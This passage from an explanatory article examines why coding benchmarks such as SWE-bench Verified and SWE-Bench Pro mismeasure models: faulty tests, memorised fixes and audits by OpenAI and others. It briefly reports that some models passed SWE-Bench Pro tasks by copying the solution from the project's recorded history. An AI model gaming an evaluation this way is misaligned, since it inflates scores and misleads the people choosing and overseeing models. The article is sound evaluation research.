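The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

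METR found this kind of error much less often. When its maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one of 27 issues. The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject correct code, but a model can still fail those problems because its code is wrong. Maintainers can also reject working code because of its poor quality. METR's sample was also small and not randomly chosen.

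### Remembered solutions

A model trained on the original fix can pass even an unfair test. One Django problem requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 problems without known faults, and the second also passes 31 of the faulty ones because it has memorized what their tests require. The first model scores 75.2% and the second 81.4%, although they are equally good at programming.

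To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the exact fix, including its line numbers. This proves that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the gain from familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing its behaviour, so the bug remained. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't lower scores on problems that appeared after the models' release, although the models needed more work to solve them. The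 disguise alone therefore doesn't seem to make problems unsolvable, and the lost points probably came from familiarity with the originals.

Familiarity with a project is different from remembering a fix. Programmers who know Django well also work better in it, and would struggle if someone renamed everything. But neither familiarity with public projects nor memory of their fixes would help a company choosing a model to work on its private code.

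Some developers now account for memorisation when they report scores. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect ones out of its headline results. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had similar faults

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from longer tasks in more varied projects, but took the tests from the projects' histories, as in SWE-bench. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

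In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a program flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

As in the earlier audit, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. OpenAI also found misleading descriptions and tests that checked so little that an unfinished solution could pass.

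If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those would be easy to pass because their tests check too little, and models could have guessed or remembered what others required. According to The Decoder, some models also copied the solution from the project's recorded history, which led the analysis firm Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro in June.

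OpenAI had a reason to dislike this benchmark, since its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on it in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. But an outside check had found similar faults months before. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks with the help of Claude. In many tasks, the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register without an email address, yet both of its tests supplied one. Another test expected a program to return false for the statement that 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the statement is true.

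### How far the comparison with ImageNet goes

Both kinds of benchmark take their answer keys from material that people made for another purpose. ImageNet's labels came from search queries, and SWE-bench's tests came from pull requests. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is like the label "computer mouse" on a photograph of a crowded desk. Each counts only one of several acceptable answers as correct, and the model is not told which.

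But a test can accept solutions that its author never thought of, as long as they behave correctly, while an ImageNet label accepts only one answer. This flexibility makes a coding benchmark harder to repair, because nobody can list every acceptable change to a program the way annotators can list every ImageNet class in a photograph. Repairing the benchmark means writing new tests, which can also be too strict or too lenient. Even after three developers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 of the 500 had serious faults.

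A classifier that has learned ImageNet's labelling habits can gain undeserved points from them even on the new pictures in ImageNet-V2. But a fix that a coding model has memorized helps with only one problem, so testing the model on new problems can reveal how much it relied on memory.

The human judgements differ too. An annotator decides whether a label fits a picture, and the model can't revise its answer. A maintainer who rejects a change usually explains what is wrong and expects another version. A change that needs two minutes of tidying and one that needs a complete rewrite both count as zero in METR's acceptance rate.
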